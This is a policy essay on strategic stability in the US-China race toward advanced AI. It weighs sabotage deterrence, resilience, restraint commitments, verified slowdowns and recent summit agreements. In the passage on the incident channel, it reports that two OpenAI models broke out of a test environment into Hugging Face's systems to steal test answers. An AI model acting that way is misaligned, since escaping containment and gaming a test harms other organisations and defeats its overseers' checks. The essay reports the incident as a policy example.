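Hendrycks and Khoja argue in effect that K is well above zero, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and its rivals could move on to harsher measures. That is reasonable, but the harsher measures amount to punishment and bring back the danger of escalation, which covert sabotage was meant to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage could help even if it failed to deter, because it would slow the project, and a state that carried on through repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, so the point about warnings fits poorly with their claim that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur.

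The two sides disagree about who the aggressor would be if sabotage led to escalation. Iskander Rehman and the other RAND critics called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance deserves that description and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. A government whose data centres had just been destroyed would probably disagree. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison supports their case less well now than it did in September 2025, because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again five months later. A nuclear-armed rival could also retaliate with weapons that Iran did not have.

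Delaney estimates a 42% chance that China would fear an American monopoly and act on that fear, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. They also imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down. Many of those cases could involve only cyberattacks and covert sabotage, but others could lead to a major war.

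### Surviving a rival's lead

A declining state attacks early because it expects to be at its rival's mercy later. It would have less need to attack if it could get through a period in which the rival was ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy for the United States on this idea, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these change. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

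This could change a decision that rests on poor evidence. In the earlier example, a state whose chance of winning a war might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 did better to attack if it thought the rumour of that fall was more than 22% likely to be true. Suppose better defences meant that its chance would fall only to 0.4. Waiting would then be worth 3.7 instead of 1.9 if the rumour was true, and the state would do better to attack only if it thought the rumour was more than 67% likely to be true. A government whose estimate had risen to 24% because of a single informant would now do better to wait.

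The same defences would not prevent an attack by a state that was certain of the shift. It would still do slightly better to fight, because waiting would be better only if its later chance of winning stayed above about 43%. Resilience therefore helps most against an uncertain threat, such as a rumoured AI system.

A nuclear power would need most of all to protect its second-strike force and the network used to command it. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that cyberattack might even discourage war between well-matched states, because commanders who can't be sure whether an enemy has broken into their systems will hesitate to begin a complicated operation. The effect depends on both sides having that doubt. A state whose AI could clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling the enemy's would have much less reason to hesitate.

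Civilian networks also need protection, and there may be little time to provide it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in a report this year that Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. One of IFP's proposals, a national effort to use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software, would take three years. Defenders could start with the most important systems, but attackers' models would keep improving in the meantime. IFP is more pessimistic about biology, where attackers mostly need knowledge but defenders need factories and supplies.

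A state also can't test its defences against an AI system it has never seen, but some precautions work however capable the system is, such as storing spare transformers or installing valves that engineers can turn by hand. These precautions may also bring economic benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience belongs in a competitive strategy because a country that falls behind early can still do well later.

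The most serious difficulty is that the proposals conflict over whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave them vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to withstand attack. Delaney advises those who prefer MAIM to an American race to stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into American projects, and those who prefer the race to harden data centres and spread training across many sites. Fortification would take years, and if Beijing were counting on its ability to sabotage an American project, it might treat the start of that work as its last chance to act.

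Mueller argues that most ways of protecting an AI industry give a state little offensive power. This is true of guards and backup generators, but if a rival believes the project they protect will be decisive, protecting it removes the rival's means of stopping it. Protecting hospitals and power grids is less provocative and still helps a state survive a period behind the leader.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

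A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would never use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, or "trample" them, as Patell and Guest put it. This would be in its own interest, because a preventive war would be terrible for the leader too. The obstacle is again the commitment problem.

A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint works better than an expensive gesture of goodwill, which doesn't help much. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 10 by exploiting its advantage. If it spends 3 on a gesture beforehand, that money is gone either way, so it still gains 10 by breaking its promise. Aggressive and peaceful states would both make the gesture to avoid an attack in the meantime, so a rival could not tell them apart. A penalty of 12 would exceed the gain from breaking the promise, so even an aggressive state would do better to keep it.

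Damage to a president's reputation would be a weak penalty, since American voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy. Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would forfeit by breaking its promise. Money is a poor choice because its value could shrink relative to the economy. A trillion dollars is about 3% of the American economy today, but would be about a quarter of 1% in ten years if AI made the economy grow by 30% a year. The United States would also eventually want its money back, and could attack after getting it.

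AI chips might work better. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. An attacking United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to act against the host and the rival at the same time. The host would have to be willing to destroy the chips, and it would become a target for anyone who wanted to damage American AI. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

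A more ambitious approach would make trampling impossible. Developers could train every advanced American model to refuse to help with it, or engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove that training at little expense. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret model without the restriction. Even a model that refused to design weapons might help invent a technology with military uses, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

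Washington could take smaller steps soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and of decisions to use force. Patell and Guest expect each step to be weak by itself, and some could backfire. For example, a new rule about AI-designed weapons might persuade Beijing that the United States was about to acquire them. The legal promises are also less convincing because the Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

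Such promises fail if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more likely to work while the rival is in doubt. In the earlier example, Beijing gave three steps a 60% chance each, and their combined chance fell just short of the 22% at which attacking became worthwhile. If promises lowered Beijing's estimate for the last step, an American threat to China's survival, to 40%, the total would fall to 14%. But if Beijing were 90% sure of each of the two steps leading to an American advantage, Washington would have to bring the estimate for the last step below about 27% to keep the total under 22%. A promise would therefore be more likely to work if Washington made it early, before the advantage looked likely.

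The promise might not have to last forever either, because China may expect to catch up. Delaney thinks commitments of this kind could help a little but finds it hard to imagine one that would bind a dominant America. Hendrycks and Khoja flatly deny that states could trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest don't claim otherwise for the hardest case, but judging by the arithmetic, a little help might be enough in easier cases.

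### Mazarr's combined strategy

Mazarr proposes a mixture of resilience and reassurance called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. This is the opposite of MAIM, and it binds the state that is behind as well as the leader. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other and invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The largest effort would go into making society able to withstand AI-driven attacks and accidents. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would keep each side constantly ready to attack first.

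The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. A state that fell behind in one field would have time to respond, and might be ahead in another. Mazarr finds that neither government has so far acted as if strategic defeat were close, but concedes that a single profound threshold could change this.

Recent evidence only partly supports this. AI is much better at some tasks than others, but progress has sped up, and Mythos brought a large jump in cyberattack ability. Uneven progress could produce a sudden lead in the field that threatens a command network. Parts of the plan may also alarm China, because it can't easily tell an investment meant to stay level from one meant to pull ahead. Still, if the promise not to attack failed, each country would be better protected than before.

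### Slowing down together

The other way to reduce the fear of a rival's lead is for everyone to slow down and prove that they have. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

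Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the signers' explanation that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that a slowdown may be needed, but that no laboratory can risk going first. The signers' position is closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, since they seem willing to hold back if the others do. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to welcome rules that would bind their competitors.

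IFP suggests a narrow meaning for "pacing". Governments and companies would agree on thresholds at which automated AI research becomes too dangerous. A company that crossed one would move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to products for customers. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Setting the thresholds would be the hard part, because researchers disagree about how much automation would speed up progress and what risks it would bring.

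An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Gordon Goldstein, 2026) quotes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic said that several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check the others. Inspectors would need to know that the chips in declared data centres were doing what their owners said, and that nobody had a large undeclared data centre.

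For declared sites, IFP lists several methods that might work without exposing company secrets. Power readings from a data centre could indicate whether it was training a model. Secure hardware inside the chips could record how their owners used them. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of computing jobs to see whether the results matched. If a laboratory disguised 1% of its jobs, rerunning 300 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time. If both sides trusted an AI inspector, it could examine secret files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

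None of these methods is ready. By IFP's account, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP proposes a contest in which teams would run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected, since parties to a real agreement would have strong reasons to cheat. Even good meters might miss the most important distinction, between AI agents doing AI research and agents writing software for a customer, because both use chips in much the same way.

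Finding undeclared data centres would depend on satellites, spies and records of chip sales. Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A hidden training run matters less the sooner inspectors find it. If an agreement halved the pace of research and one country secretly worked at full speed for six months, it would gain three months of ordinary progress. That might be tolerable while the American lead is about seven months. If AI were speeding up its own development, six months of cheating could produce a much larger gain.

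Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other weapons, because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses. Armies and companies use AI for almost everything, often in the same form, so an inspector who saw enough to prove compliance would also see industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

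They instead propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it a detectable digital mark. Governments have created such differences before, though not always on purpose. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the space rockets stood above ground. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and foreign markets.

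This could make AI-enabled weapons easier to count, but it would do little about a secret leap in general ability. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the leading countries will reach major advances close together, and that these advances will be fairly visible because companies want publicity. A government that fears a hidden lead accepts neither assumption. IFP's methods address secrecy more directly and would shrink the dead zone if they worked, since they are meant to answer one narrow question without revealing anything else.

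China's interest in slowing down is uncertain. Goldstein notes that Anthropic's analysis of a slowdown did not mention China, and suspects that Beijing wants safeguards mainly to reduce the American advantage. Even two sincere governments would find it difficult to agree on terms, because freezing present positions would leave China behind, while letting China catch up first would require Washington to give up its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that neither government would accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop violations, and they see this as another reason to keep sabotage available.

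### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest commitment dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Each government published its own account of the meeting, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is not a treaty and includes no inspections. It covers only the final decision, so either country could still let AI interpret a missile warning or recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the order.

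After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack by a government. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent those days believing that the American government was attacking it.

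A channel helps only if the other side answers and believes what it hears. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An explanation is easy to give even if it is false, so a government that suspected sabotage would want evidence such as the attacking system's records. Patell and Guest value regular talks mainly as a place to negotiate stronger commitments. IFP wants the new dialogue to produce shared guidelines on automated AI research and to prepare verification methods.

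Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump spoke of an agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

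| Date | Commitment | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | American announcement |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
| November 2026 | AI "always under human control" | China's account |
| November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks |

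The Shenzhen accounts may not describe the same promise. China's wording could refer to AI systems that escape their makers, not specifically to weapons. Bessent's version is about military decisions, but even a careless approval could satisfy it. Until the two governments publish a common text, each can interpret the understanding differently and accuse the other of breaking it. Neither has publicly accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI or offered to let the other inspect its data centres.
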